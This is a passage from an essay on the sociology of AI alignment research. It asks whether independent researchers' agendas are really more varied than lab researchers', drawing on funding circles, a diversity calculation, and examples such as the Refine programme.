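Labs keep some of their research secret, so people at different companies may explore different ideas for longer. Independents tend to post early on the same forum, where a few discouraging comments from respected readers could put many people off the same idea. The disadvantage of this secrecy comes later, when a company's publication rules keep outsiders from learning which ideas failed.

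### Are independents any more varied?

All the arguments for protecting independents' agendas hold only if those agendas are different. Many independents read LessWrong, apply to the same few funders and know one another socially. The magazine Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, describes researchers in London and the Bay Area who live with, work with and date people from the same circle. Alex Altair, an independent researcher, told the magazine that when he was choosing people for his new team, Dovetail, it was much easier to take someone he already knew.

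Funders may reinforce this. A former LTFF manager left after FTX collapsed and decided not to return, having become sceptical of a system that moved money mainly within existing social circles with little supervision. According to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), effective altruism, the movement behind many of these funders, heavily influences the direction of AI safety research as a whole.

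If the objection is right, most of the loss in the invented example disappears. Suppose the independents' twenty agendas are twenty versions of one idea. Before anyone moves, the field has three agendas with a 20% share each and one with 40%, so the effective number is 3.6. After thirty people join the labs' agendas, three have 30% each and one has 10%, and the effective number is still 3.6. Klinger and colleagues avoid part of this problem by also using measures that account for how closely topics are related. Nobody has done the same for independent alignment researchers, so any estimate of the loss depends on a judgement about how different their ideas are.

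The best-known cases suggest that people in the same social circle can still have very different agendas, at least when funders have enough money to support people they disagree with. Wentworth and Byrnes, for example, work on very different agendas, although both post on LessWrong and have applied to the LTFF.

Disagreement also seems common in the wider field. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), based on interviews with 17 experts, found more opposition to the standard views of AI risk than the interviewer had expected. One reader of Transformer's article thought the criticism was a few years out of date and called the diversity of research agendas astounding. Neither source separates independents from employees. If people at labs, nonprofits and universities already disagree this much, the field may lose less when an independent takes a job.

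Adam Shimi deliberately tried to increase the variety. In 2022, a year after the LTFF had funded his own independent research, he ran Refine, a three-month programme that paid people to develop new conceptual approaches to alignment. He ran it at Conjecture, an AI company in London, so he was using an organization to produce the kind of new frames that Wentworth expected from people outside organizations. Refine had only one small cohort, too few people to show whether a programme can reliably produce new frames.

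People with the weakest ties to the alignment community, such as a researcher from another field who has never posted on LessWrong, may be the most likely to bring in something new. They are also the hardest for funders to assess, because nobody the funders trust can vouch for them. A funder who wants a wider range of research agendas may therefore have to spend more time assessing strangers and accept that more of those grants will fail.
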